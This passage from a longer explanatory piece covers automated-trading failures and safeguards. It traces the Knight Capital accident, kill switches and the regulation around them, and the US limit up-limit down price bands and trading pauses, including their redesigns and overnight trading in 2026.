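On August 1 the seven updated servers processed the orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which sent child orders in rapid sequence. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but didn't pass that information to the router. Knight turned 212 small orders into more than 4 million trades, nearly 1,500 a second, in 397 million shares of 154 stocks. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of 80 of the stocks. It was short about $3.15 billion of the other 74, meaning it had sold shares it didn't have and would need to buy them later.

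Knight's trading also affected other investors. In 75 of the stocks, Knight did more than a fifth of the trading and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of those, the price moved more than 10% and Knight did over half the trading. Some people who traded these stocks that morning got a better price than they otherwise would have, and others got a worse one.

### Why no control stopped it

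Knight's systems checked orders for mistakes before they reached the router. These checks could not catch the bad orders, because the router itself created them.

The first warning came at 8:01 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30, when an internal system sent the first of 97 e-mails to a group of employees. The e-mails named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Other orders for the new program, which customers had marked for pre-market trading, triggered them. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC concluded that a procedure for monitoring them could have prevented the event. That is probably right, but an employee reading them would also have needed to know what Power Peg was, nine years after the firm stopped using it.

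The router had a price collar, which kept an order's price limit within 9.5% of the best quote when the parent order arrived. The collar didn't apply to orders that Knight received before the market opened and that were meant for the opening auction, which included all 212 orders. Even if it had applied, it would have been a poor defense, because the fault was in the number of shares, and a program can buy far too many shares at normal prices.

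The unwanted trades collected in Knight's 33 Account, which held, among other things, trades that the firm's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. At that morning's average pace, the unwanted positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second, and they finished at more than 3,000 times the limit.

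Knight's main risk monitor, PMON, displayed positions after trades had happened. It sent no automatic alerts and didn't show the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. It also fell behind when volume was heavy, which made its figures wrong. Even so, senior staff noticed the large positions in the 33 Account when the market opened. They couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from, because the account mixed trades from several sources.

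One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown that stopped certain strategies from trading when losses passed a limit, but the router had nothing similar.

The missing check is simple enough to write down. For a parent order of Q shares, the system should send a new child order of n shares only if

E + O + n ≤ Q

where E is the number of shares already traded and O is the number in child orders still open. Once a customer's order for 500 shares is complete, E is 500 and every further child order fails the test. The check needs no view about prices or the customer's finances. It does need a count of E from outside the router, for instance from the exchanges' own trade reports, since the router's count was the part that had broken.

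European supervisors now expect firms to have this check, though the guidance isn't binding. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, tells firms to compare the running total of child orders with the parent order to guard against loops in the program.

The market's safeguards didn't help much either. The Industry Working Group (2012), a committee of exchanges, brokers and investors that met after the accident, noted that most prices hadn't moved far enough to trigger the single-stock pauses. For the same reason, exchanges couldn't cancel most of the trades as clearly erroneous, and Knight had to keep them.

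### Repairs on a running system

Knight had no written plan for an emergency like this and left the response mainly to its technology team, who looked for the fault while the router kept trading.

In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Undoing the latest change is a standard first step and usually a sensible one. But those servers still had the old Power Peg code, and orders with the reused flag were still coming in. With the new code gone, these orders activated Power Peg on the seven servers as well as the eighth.

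The team was trying to work out what was wrong with the router, which was hard. To disconnect it, they only needed to know that something was wrong, which was much easier to judge and which senior staff could see from the firm's trading positions. The SEC faulted Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes. A stop after five minutes would have left it with a loss of around $50 million and about $740 million of unwanted positions, assuming both grew evenly. This is a rough estimate, since the pace surely varied and the failed repair made things worse partway through.

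Knight had a smaller warning ten months earlier, in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. Its reviews under the Market Access Rule had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a yearly certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied, and nobody had intended or noticed this wording.

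Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule. By then Knight had merged with another trading company, GETCO.

### How a kill switch works

A kill switch blocks new orders and sends cancellations for orders still waiting in the market. It can't undo trades. A cancellation may reach the exchange just after the order has traded, so the firm has to compare its records with the exchange's before it knows what it owns.

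A person can press the kill switch, or a program can trigger it when losses, positions or message counts exceed a limit. Several parties may have their own switch, and each can see and stop different things.

| Who stops the trading | What they can stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's traders or risk staff | One program, one desk or the whole firm | They may look for the cause first, as Knight did |
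| The broker-dealer that provides access | Everything a customer sends through it | It can't see what the customer does through other brokers |
| The exchange | A member's orders on that exchange | It can't see hedges or losses elsewhere |
| The clearing house, which completes trades if one side fails | Potentially a firm's trading on many exchanges | It learns of trades only after they happen, sometimes much later |

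The Industry Working Group suggested a combined control at the clearing house, where trades from all the exchanges come together, but only as a longer-term project. This was because some firms in 2012 held back their trade data until late in the day so that they could offset purchases against sales first. The clearing house for US shares had asked the SEC in 2006 for a rule requiring nearly immediate reports, but the SEC was still reviewing it six years later.

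A trader has reasons to hesitate before stopping a profitable program, since stopping it for a false alarm costs money and the trader has to explain the decision. EU rules require a second group to monitor the programs independently of the traders. In ESMA's view, the head of a trading desk isn't independent enough for this. Knight had relied on its IT staff for nearly everything, but ESMA thinks an IT department lacks the authority to challenge a trader.

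A kill switch can leave a firm exposed by stopping a hedge partway through. Suppose a firm buys $10 million of index futures and starts selling the matching shares as a hedge. When it has sold $4 million of shares, a kill switch cancels the remaining sell orders. The firm now has $6 million of unhedged futures, and a 2% fall in the market would cost it $120,000. Someone has to finish the hedge another way, perhaps through a different program or broker, and preferably according to a plan the firm made beforehand.

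Exchanges also offer cancel-on-disconnect, which automatically cancels a firm's open orders if its connection drops. The firm's computer and the exchange send each other short messages at regular intervals to confirm the connection, and the exchange also cancels the orders if these messages stop. This protects a firm that can no longer update its prices, because faster traders would otherwise trade against its outdated orders. It also means that unplugging a program works as a crude kill switch. But a brief network fault can cause the exchange to cancel one half of a hedge, and a runaway program won't trigger the control if it stays connected, as Knight's router did.

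Futures exchanges had such tools by 2020. Morgan Lewis' *Farewell Reg AT, Hello Electronic Trading Principles* lists examples the CFTC gave that year, including the CME's kill switch and the automatic cancellation of open orders at ICE Futures US.

### What the exchanges proposed after Knight

The SEC held a public roundtable on trading technology on October 2, 2012, two months after the accident. Four days before the roundtable, the Industry Working Group sent a letter proposing that each exchange track a broker-dealer's exposure through the day and shut off the firm's trading if its exposure went over a limit. The system would be compulsory for every broker-dealer on the exchange.

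The exposure measure adds up the value of the firm's position in each stock, ignoring whether the firm has bought or sold:

exposure = |V₁| + |V₂| + |V₃| + …

Here V₁ is the net value of the position in the first stock, V₂ in the second, and so on. In the group's example, a firm buys 100 shares at $10 and sells 40 of them, which leaves it with $600 of that stock. It sells short 100 shares of another stock at $5 and buys back 20, which leaves it short $400. Its exposure is $600 plus $400, or $1,000.

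Adding the two positions without their signs keeps short sales in one stock from offsetting purchases in another. If they did offset each other, the exposure in the example would be only $200, and Knight's at the end would have been about $350 million rather than $6.65 billion.

The formula counts only completed trades, so it misses open orders. It would also show almost no exposure for a program that repeatedly bought and sold the same stock at a small loss, even while the program was losing the firm money. The group was still considering triggers based on volume and on open orders, which could catch these cases. Markets Media's *SEC Addresses Market Technology* reports that a panelist named Pastina described a volume-based version at the roundtable.

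Under the proposed shutdown procedure, the exchange would first send automatic alerts when a firm reached set percentages of its limit. The firm could then investigate and, if the trading was legitimate, raise the limit. If the firm went over the limit, the exchange would end the firm's trading session and might tell other exchanges confidentially. Trading could restart only after an authorized person at the firm confirmed by voice that it should. Requiring that confirmation is a good idea because it stops a program from reconnecting and repeating the same error. Letting the firm raise its own limit is riskier, as the warnings dismissed at Citigroup suggest.

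The group also wanted firms to make better use of drop copies, which are duplicate trade reports that an exchange sends over a separate connection. A firm can compare them with its own records even when its main system is slow or wrong, as PMON was.

Global Custodian's *Exchanges Address SEC Concerns on Technology Glitches* reported that the exchanges were still working toward a consensus on a kill switch after a later meeting with SEC Chair Mary Jo White.

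### A rule in Europe, principles in the US

EU law requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch. The rule is Article 12 of RTS 6, a technical standard under MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets. A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its open orders, including those from its clients, at any or all of the venues it uses. Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality* dates the current EU version from January 3, 2018.

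The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. This lets it stop the source of a problem without halting all its trading. Knight's staff could see billions of dollars of positions but not their source, so they couldn't easily have known which program to turn off.

One firm or adviser asked whether the rule meant connecting every system to a single button that cancels everything. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) called an effective kill function essential for managing risk and keeping markets orderly. The rule itself specifies what a firm must be able to do and lets the firm decide how to build it.

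Exchanges also need a kill switch. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires them to cancel a member's open orders in three situations: when the member asks because a technical problem prevents it from cancelling them itself, when the order book contains mistaken duplicates, and when the exchange or a regulator has suspended the member. The first situation would cover a firm whose own kill switch had failed.

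The US futures regulator, the CFTC, tried to write detailed rules and gave up. In 2013 it asked the industry more than 120 questions about risk controls. Faegre Drinker's *CFTC Withdraws Regulation AT and Proposes New Electronic Trading Risk Principles* traces this step to the Flash Crash and to Knight. In December 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT, which would have required prescribed risk controls at the trading firm, its broker and the exchange, so that each order passed three sets. Some trading firms would have had to register with the CFTC for the first time and give it their source code on request, without a subpoena.

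The industry objected to nearly all of it. After a public roundtable in June 2016, the CFTC received 19 more letters, all expressing concern. A revised version that November cut the three levels to two, but commenters still found it too prescriptive and costly. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020). The vote was 3–2, and on the same day the commissioners voted 4–1 to propose general principles instead, according to *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020) by FIA, the futures industry's trade association. The CFTC adopted the principles in December 2020, as Rosen reported in *CFTC approves electronic trading and bankruptcy rulemakings in year’s final open meeting* (2020).

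All three principles place duties on the exchange. It must have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, apply risk controls to every electronic order for the same purpose, and tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The principles don't require a kill switch or any other specific tool, and an exchange complies if its measures are reasonable.

Heath Tarbert, then the CFTC's chairman, argued that Regulation AT would have frozen a list of controls drawn up in 2015, while trading volume had since grown by more than half. That objection is fair for a long technical list but much weaker for a basic duty, such as being able to cancel every order immediately. The EU set out that duty in three short paragraphs without naming any technology. Brian Quintenz, another commissioner who supported the principles, said they merely codified what exchanges already did,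 so they probably changed little at first. The withdrawal of Regulation AT also left the CFTC without the direct duties that the rule would have placed on trading firms, where a fault like Knight's begins.

### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

A kill switch that nobody has tried under pressure may not work, and there is little public evidence on how well firms test theirs.

In Britain, where RTS 6 also applies, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and many ran them on an internal server that blocked any order that failed a check. Firms generally released new programs slowly, and some began with small live trades that staff watched closely. That would have given Knight a chance to spot the fault while its losses were still small.

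The weaknesses were less technical. Some firms hadn't made clear who was responsible for a control or for releasing a program, and some tested against too narrow a range of market conditions. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the supplier's simulations. According to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA obtained formal commitments to improve, called attestations, from two of the ten firms. It published no finding specifically on kill switches, though its review covered the standard that requires them.

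A flash crash in the Nordic markets in 2022 prompted a review of pre-trade controls across the EU, which ESMA followed with a briefing in February 2026. Most firms had the controls, but they ran them in different ways, and not always robustly. ESMA says a firm should consider retesting its trading system after certain changes, including a change to the kill switch's logic. It also wants firms that use outside suppliers to be able to suspend or end trading without the supplier's consent.

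EU firms must also show that their trading systems can handle twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. Testing the kill switch during the same exercise would make sense, because a cancellation command that works instantly when volume is low could get stuck behind thousands of orders from the program it is supposed to stop.

In the US, the market access chapter of FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) doesn't mention kill switches. But FINRA's examiners criticize firms for having unconnected control systems, and a firm with such systems may switch off one connection while the others keep sending orders. None of these documents includes figures on how often firms test a kill switch or how long it takes to cancel all orders.

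### The danger of stopping a large trader

Some people in the industry thought kill switches could do more harm than the faults they stop. *Kill switches may lead to systemic risk, expert warns*, a Risk.net article, reported this view as regulators' interest grew after Knight. BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren’t a “big red easy button”* reported that executives at the SEC's roundtable warned against a switch that trips too easily. The phrase "big red easy button" came from Anna Ewing, Nasdaq's chief information officer. MacSweeney's *It's Time to Get Serious About Software Testing, Says SEC Roundtable* quoted her as supporting kill switches, but only as part of a layered system.

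The risk to the firm comes from its hedges. Suppose a market maker owns $50 million of shares that it bought on one exchange and has sold $50 million of futures on another. Its overall risk is small, but the stock exchange can see only the shares, so under the Industry Working Group's formula the firm's exposure there is the full $50 million. If the exchange then shuts the firm off, the firm can't sell shares there as it buys back the futures. It could use another stock exchange, unless the first has warned the others and they have shut the firm off too.

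When a kill switch cuts off a firm, other traders lose a source of liquidity. In the Flash Crash, many firms' automatic shutdowns helped empty the order books, and a kill switch deliberately imposes the same kind of shutdown on one firm. Tarbert counted the sudden disappearance of a market maker's orders among the disruptions that exchanges should guard against. Cutting off all of Knight would have removed a firm that did a tenth of the trading in US-listed shares.

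But stopping the faulty router would have been enough. It handled only about 1% of US trading, and most of Knight's business could have kept running without it. ESMA describes a similar range of responses, in which a firm can stop one algorithm in a single stock, market or client account, then stop it everywhere, and use the full kill switch only if that isn't enough. Proposals to halt AI trading and the shutdown tools of AI companies involve the same choice between stopping one program and stopping everything.

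Another option is to warn a firm before shutting off its trading. Panelists at the roundtable wanted several thresholds and time for the firm to explain before the kill switch was triggered, according to SIFMA's *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, a summary from the securities industry's trade group. Warnings work when a position builds up over an hour. At Knight's average rate of loss, a five-minute conversation would have cost around $50 million, so a position that builds up very fast needs an automatic stop.

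A kill switch can also allow orders that reduce a position while blocking those that add to it, which would let the market maker sell its shares. This is harder when the hedge is on another exchange. If the firm sold its shares without also buying back its futures, it would reduce the exposure that the stock exchange measures but increase its real risk.

The objection is strong against a switch that stops a whole firm because one exchange's measure of its size is too high, but much weaker against a switch triggered by evidence of a malfunction. A healthy hedging program can build up a large position, but it shouldn't produce thousands of trades that match neither a customer's order nor one of the firm's strategies. Knight's 33 Account was filling up with such trades from the first minutes, and a narrow switch connected to that account could have stopped the router without anyone having to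 decide how large a position was acceptable.

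## Price bands and pauses for single stocks

Credit limits and kill switches act on one firm at a time, so they do little to stop a price collapse that many firms contribute to, as in the Flash Crash. US exchanges therefore also set a price band for each stock, a range outside which it may not trade, whoever sends the order. If selling or buying holds the price at the edge of the band for more than 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes on every exchange.

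The rule is called the limit up-limit down plan, or LULD Plan. The exchanges and FINRA run it together, and the SEC must approve their changes to it. It began as a pilot in April 2013 and became permanent in April 2019. It covers nearly all US-listed shares, along with exchange-traded funds and similar products, which hold a basket of assets but trade like a single share.

### The procedure

Two data processors, which combine prices from all the exchanges, calculate the bands and publish them. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes the current version, which works roughly like this:

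1. Start the day with a reference price. This is the price in the listing exchange's opening auction, or the previous day's close if the stock opens without a trade.
2. Keep a running average of the prices of eligible trades over the last five minutes.
3. Replace the reference price with this average once the two are at least 1% apart, but not until the old reference price has stood for 30 seconds.
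4. Set the bands a fixed percentage above and below the reference price, rounded to the nearest cent.
5. Block trades outside the bands. Traders may still bid below the lower band or offer above the upper one, but the processors mark those quotes as unexecutable.
6. If the lowest offer falls to the lower band, or the highest bid rises to the upper band, declare a "limit state". The reference price freezes, and trades can take place only at the band.
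7. End the limit state if, within 15 seconds, other traders take all the shares quoted at the band or the traders who posted those quotes cancel them. Otherwise, the listing exchange pauses trading for five minutes.
8. Collect orders during the pause, then reopen with an auction. The auction price becomes the new reference price.

The width of the band depends on the stock's tier and its previous closing price. Tier 1 contains the stocks in the S&P 500 and Russell 1000 indexes and the more heavily traded exchange-traded products, except those that use leverage to multiply an index's moves. Tier 2 contains almost everything else.

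| Previous closing price | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3.00 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3.00 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less |

These widths double for the last 25 minutes of the day, except for Tier 2 stocks above $3. Cheap stocks need wide bands because even a small price change is a large percentage of their price. One cent is 2% of a 50-cent share but 0.03% of a $30 share.

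Price bands would prevent a sale at $12.00 in the thin order book described earlier, which has bids for 300 shares at $20.00 and then nothing until $12.00. Suppose a market order to sell 1,000 shares arrives when the reference price is $20 and the band is 5%, making the lower limit $19.00. The first 300 shares sell at $20.00, but the bid at $12.00 can't be filled because it is below the limit. If the exchange then offers the other 700 shares at $19.00, the stock enters a limit state, and anyone who thinks it is worth $20 has 15 seconds to buy at a 5% discount.

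Fifteen seconds is enough time for a trading program to respond, but it gives a person very little. SEC economists Moise and Flaherty (2017) found in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* that more than 90% of limit states in mid-2014 ended within five seconds. In 2025, about 11% of limit states led to a pause.

The procedure has a gap when the best bid is below the lower band but the lowest offer is still inside the bands. This "straddle state" doesn't trigger an automatic pause, so the stock stays open, but nobody can sell to the highest bidder. The listing exchange may declare a pause if trading looks abnormal, but apparently none did in the data that Moise and Flaherty examined. Most straddle states ended within seconds, but in less than four months of 2014, more than 4,000 in Tier 2 lasted over half an hour.

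### Why a band is not a floor

Suppose a Tier 1 stock has a reference price of $100, so it can trade between $95 and $105. Sellers push the price down, and the five-minute average falls with it. At an average of $99.20, the bands don't move because the change is less than 1%. Once the average falls to $99.00, the bands can move, but only if the reference price is at least 30 seconds old. If the average is $98.50 when they move, the new bands are $93.58 and $103.43, and the exchanges allow a trade at $94 that they would have blocked under the old bands.

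The bands can follow a falling price a long way down. A stock that loses a steady 1% a minute, with its trades spread evenly over time, trades about 2.5% below its five-minute average. The reference price can lag the average by up to another 1%, so the stock is never more than about 3.5% below its reference price. It therefore never touches the 5% band, even though it loses 26% of its value in half an hour. It would reach the band only if it fell somewhat faster than 1.5% a minute.

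Price bands limit how fast a stock's price can move, which gives buyers time to arrive if a fall was a mistake. The price can still drop after a pause, since the reopening auction can set it well below the old band.

A fixed floor would be worse when a company really has lost a quarter of its value, because the processors can't distinguish that loss from a shortage of buyers. The SEC (2019) described the choice of width as a balance, since wide bands let people trade at prices far from what a stock is worth, while narrow ones cause pauses that interfere with price discovery, the process by which trading finds a price that reflects what people know.

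### What the bands replaced

Before 2010, exchanges had their own controls. From October 2006, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) used "liquidity replenishment points", which temporarily switched a stock from automatic to manual trading if its price moved too far. The stock kept trading on other exchanges, where its price could differ. By 2013, NYSE and its sister exchange, which had the same control, handled only 12% to 13% of trading volume. A control that covers so little of the market can't do much, and it gives traders a reason to send their orders elsewhere.

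In June 2010, the SEC approved pauses that stopped trading in a stock on all trading venues at once if its price moved 10% within five minutes. It extended them to all remaining stocks in June 2011. But completed trades triggered these pauses, so at least one bad trade had to happen first, and a single mistaken trade could halt a healthy stock. Price bands work from quotes instead, so they can prevent the bad trade.

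Exchanges could also cancel "clearly erroneous" trades afterward, as they did after the Flash Crash. This protects the seller at an absurd price but can hurt the buyer. Suppose a $20 stock crashes, and a trader buys 1,000 shares at $8 and sells them a minute later at $15. The exchange then cancels every trade at least 60% away from the old price, which includes the purchase but not the sale. The trader now owes 1,000 shares and has to buy them at $20, which turns a $7,000 profit into a $5,000 loss.

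Traders who fear that their trades will be cancelled afterward will stay away from a crashing stock, just when buyers are most needed. Blocking bad trades before they happen avoids this problem, because every trade that does happen can stand.

The bands didn't end trade cancellations. During the pilot, the bands for Tier 1 stocks above $50 and Tier 2 stocks above $25 were wider than the exchanges' guidelines for an erroneous trade, so a trade inside the bands could still be cancelled. SIFMA asked for every trade inside the bands to stand. The SEC replied in 2019 that the cancellation rules were in the exchanges' own rulebooks, and that it would consider any changes they proposed.

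### Pauses for no reason

Moise and Flaherty compared pauses under the old rule, from December 2012 to early April 2013, with pauses in the summer of 2014, when the bands applied to all stocks. In Tier 1, pauses fell from 0.44 a day to 0.21, or about one a week. In Tier 2, they rose from 0.49 a day to 29.19.

Pauses rose sixtyfold under a rule that the SEC expected to reduce them. Part of the reason may be that the bands were narrower than the old thresholds, especially for Tier 2. But many of the pauses came from a flaw in how the processors chose the first reference price of the day.

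If a stock did not trade in the opening auction, the processors used the midpoint between the first bid and the first offer, which can be far apart for a rarely traded stock. Suppose a stock worth about $10 opens with a bid of $9 and an offer of $19. The midpoint is $14, and the opening bands, which for such a stock were then set 20% above and below the midpoint, run from $11.20 to $16.80. An offer to sell at $10, a reasonable price, is below the lower band, so trading could pause even though nothing has happened to the stock.

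Amendment 10 to the plan, which the SEC approved in April 2016, replaced the midpoint with the previous day's close as the reference price. Hughes, in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the "Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan*, another SEC staff paper, found that pauses became more than 75% less frequent after the change. The drop was largest in Tier 2 and in the first half hour of trading, where the flaw should have mattered most. This is convincing evidence that the old reference price, not wild trading, had caused most of the pauses. As with Citigroup's missing index price, a reasonable limit had relied on a wrong number.

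The schedule of the bands also caused pauses. At first, the bands were twice their usual width until 9:45 a.m. each trading day. A quote 15% from the reference price in a Tier 2 stock was therefore within the bands at 9:44 and outside them a minute later. In the summer of 2014, 36% of Tier 2 pauses began in the five minutes after the change.

The exchanges ended the double-width price bands at the open as part of the 2019 amendment that made the plan permanent. Their analysis of past data suggested that limit states and pauses in the opening minutes could quadruple for ordinary stocks, but they expected traders to adapt their quotes. In 2025, 17% of all pauses came in the first 15 minutes, compared with 24% of Tier 2 pauses in 2014. Any surge doesn't seem to have lasted, though too much else changed in those years to compare the figures reliably.

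The evidence on whether the bands reduced bad trades is mixed. Moise and Flaherty found no overall drop in cancelled trades under the bands, while the exchanges' 2015 assessment found fewer cases in which one stock had six or more cancelled trades in a day. These findings can both be true because one accident may produce hundreds of cancelled trades but count as one case. Moise and Flaherty also had to count every cancelled trade in their data, including those cancelled for reasons other than a wrong price. A third SEC staff paper, by Hughes, Ritter and Zhang, found signs that the bands reduced extreme but temporary price swings compared with the old pauses, though the result depended on their method.

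### Whether a pause calms a stock

Stocks are usually volatile after a pause, but they would probably have been volatile anyway, since a sharp price move caused the pause. To measure the effect of the pause itself, researchers need to compare these cases with similar price moves that did not lead to a pause.

Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, compared trading pauses with similar price moves from before the rules existed. Of the 1,513 pauses on Nasdaq between June 2010 and June 2014, under both the old rule and the bands, they kept the 195 with enough trading before and after to measure. They matched these with 1,755 price moves of more than 5% within five minutes, in the same stocks and the same direction, from January 2009 to May 2010. They compared how volatility, trading costs and the order book changed in the hour before and after each pause or price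 move.

For about half an hour after trading resumed from a pause, volatility was around twice as high as after the matched moves. Spreads were about 20% wider and stayed wider for an hour. Volatility and spreads were also higher before the pause began. This fits the magnet effect, in which a price tends to move faster towards a halt threshold because traders expect the halt.

But the pauses did seem to help traders find a new price after sharp rises. When a stock jumped and no pause followed, its price typically kept rising for about four more minutes before it settled. With a pause, the prices implied by waiting orders were close to the eventual level within a minute. After sharp falls, however, prices settled about as quickly without a pause, even though the rule was introduced after a crash.

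Traders also took the pauses seriously. They eventually cancelled about 70% of the orders they placed during one, compared with more than 80% in normal trading, and over half were still in the order book when trading resumed. Before a pause, the best levels of the book held about 25% more shares than in the matched cases. Hautsch and Horvath think people willing to trade against a sudden move stay in the market because the prospect of a pause protects them. In the Flash Crash, firms without that protection had stopped trading.

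The estimate of extra volatility is probably too high. Before the price bands were introduced, a stock had to move 10% to trigger a pause, but the comparison group includes moves of just over 5%. Some of the paused stocks were therefore already in more trouble than the stocks they were compared with. The study also leaves out thinly traded stocks, which have most of the pauses. The mismatch in the comparison group matters less for the study's finding that prices settle early in the pause. That finding led Hautsch and Horvath to suggest that pauses could be shorter.

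Older research, by contrast, suggests that longer halts work better. In a study that Moise and Flaherty summarize, Christie and colleagues (2002) compared Nasdaq halts that ended after five minutes with halts that ended the next morning, after a 90-minute reopening period. Volatility and trading costs were lower after the longer halts. But overnight halts are hardly practical for dozens of stocks a day, and these measures don't capture the harm of being unable to sell during the halt.

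Brogaard and Roshak (2016), also in that summary, found that the 2010 pauses made extreme price moves rarer but left prices slower to reflect information. Together, the studies support pauses as protection against absurd prices but give little reason to expect calmer trading afterwards.

European exchanges use a variant called a volatility interruption. Each exchange sets its own trigger, which switches the stock from continuous trading to a short auction. Spain's exchange introduced these auctions in 2001, and the German system Xetra has them too. Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, studied the London version, in which the length of the auction after a suspension varies. Researchers can therefore test whether longer auctions lead to better trading afterwards, which they cannot do with the fixed five-minute pauses in the US. Because each exchange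 interrupts trading separately, a stock may go on trading elsewhere while its main exchange has stopped, a problem NYSE also had before 2010.

### August 24, 2015

The bands had their hardest test on the morning of August 24, 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after markets fell around the world. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* gives the SEC's count of 1,278 pauses. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each, while the other 80% of such products had none.

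Exchange-traded funds were vulnerable because they rely on arbitrage to keep their prices in line with the shares they hold. Normally, if a fund trades below the value of those shares, arbitrageurs buy the fund and sell the shares until the gap closes. To do this, they need to know what the shares are worth. That morning, NYSE's own safeguards delayed the opening of nearly half of the shares that the funds held. Arbitrageurs could not value the funds reliably or hedge a purchase, so many funds had sellers but few buyers.

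Fund prices then fell far enough to trigger pauses of their own. SEC Chair Mary Jo White told an advisory committee that some funds traded well below the value of their holdings (Markets Media, *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*). Each safeguard worked on a single security, but the prices of a fund and its holdings depend on each other, so halting one made it harder to trade the other at a sensible price.

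Missing share prices can't fully explain the swings in fund prices. A large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index also swung wildly, even though all Nasdaq-listed stocks had opened on time.

The repeated pauses came partly from the way trading restarted. Suppose a fund worth $100 reopens at $80 because few buyers joined the auction. The $80 becomes the new reference price, and a 5% band allows trades only up to $84. When buyers return and bid the price back towards $100, they hit the upper band and cause another pause, which delays the recovery. A group of trading firms and fund managers wrote to the SEC that the narrowing of the bands at 9:45 had made this worse.

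Under the rules at the time, other exchanges could also resume trading after ten minutes if the listing exchange had not reopened the stock. This spread the few available buyers across exchanges when they were needed in the listing exchange's auction.

Amendments 12 and 13, in force since November 2017, addressed both problems. Other exchanges must now wait for the listing exchange's auction. If the auction doesn't produce a price within its permitted range, the listing exchange extends the auction and widens the range, repeating this as necessary. A fund that would have reopened too low now has a better chance of attracting buyers before that price becomes the next reference price.

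When the SEC made the plan permanent in 2019, the exchanges had not yet published an analysis of data on these two amendments. They said that reopenings had gone well, including in the volatile markets of February 2018, but that nothing like August 24 had happened since.

### When the exchange's own systems fail

The bands depend on exchanges and data processors working properly, and there were failures in 2023 and 2024. On January 24, 2023, a manual error involving NYSE's backup system caused the exchange to skip the opening auctions in many of its stocks. Without an auction to set a single starting price, early orders traded against whatever orders were in the book, and some large companies' shares rose or fell sharply within moments. The bands triggered pauses in dozens of stocks but could not replace the missing auctions, and NYSE later cancelled thousands of trades.

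On June 3, 2024, a fault at the processor for NYSE-listed stocks produced incorrect price bands, which led to mistaken pauses in about 40 stocks. Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares had been trading above $600,000 but appeared to fall by more than 99%, to $185.10. NYSE cancelled those trades.

A limit that applies on every exchange needs a common source of prices, so a fault in that source affects every exchange at once. Broker-dealers therefore have good reason to keep their own price checks even though the market has bands. A check against the previous day's close would have rejected an order to sell a $600,000 share for $185, whatever the processor was publishing. The 2024 fault also shows why the exchanges have kept the power to cancel trades, despite its drawbacks.

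### The plan in 2026 and trading at night

Pauses are now routine. The LULD Operating Committee counted 10,763 pauses in 2025, or about 43 a day, up 22% from 8,787 in 2024. Limit states rose 29% to 97,195. About two-thirds of the pauses were in Tier 2 company stocks priced at $3 or more. The roughly 1,000 company stocks in Tier 1 together averaged fewer than one pause a day.

The committee concluded that the bands did not need recalibrating. Its figures show that the plan runs steadily and rarely interrupts trading in large companies, but they don't show how many pauses were useful. To judge that, the committee would need to check prices after each pause, as Moise and Flaherty did. They found that after 87% of Tier 1 pauses in the summer of 2014, the price was back near its old level within a minute of reopening. The pauses may have brought buyers back, but it's also possible that the buyers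 were about to return anyway.

In the past year, the committee worked mainly on overnight trading. Private venues already offered it, and it made up 0.8% of US trading in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.1% in 2021, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Nasdaq, NYSE's Arca exchange and others scheduled their own sessions, from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., to begin on December 6, 2026.

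The daytime method's five-minute average would work badly at night, when many stocks may go five minutes without a trade. There would often be no trades to average, or only one at an unrepresentative price. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) instead allows bands that stay fixed all night. The listing exchange takes two prices, the official close and the last normal-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m. It sets the lower band 20% below the lower price and the upper band 20% above the higher one.

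For example, a stock might close at $100, then fall to $94 in evening trading after bad news. Its overnight bands would be $75.20 and $120.00. The bands use both prices so they don't depend entirely on a close that the news has made outdated.

Unlike the daytime bands, the overnight bands set a floor, but only until 4 a.m. The exchanges chose that hour so that prices could respond freely to the results companies often publish early in the morning. The plan has no bands from then until 9:30, so a stock stuck at its lower overnight limit can fall below it at 4 a.m.

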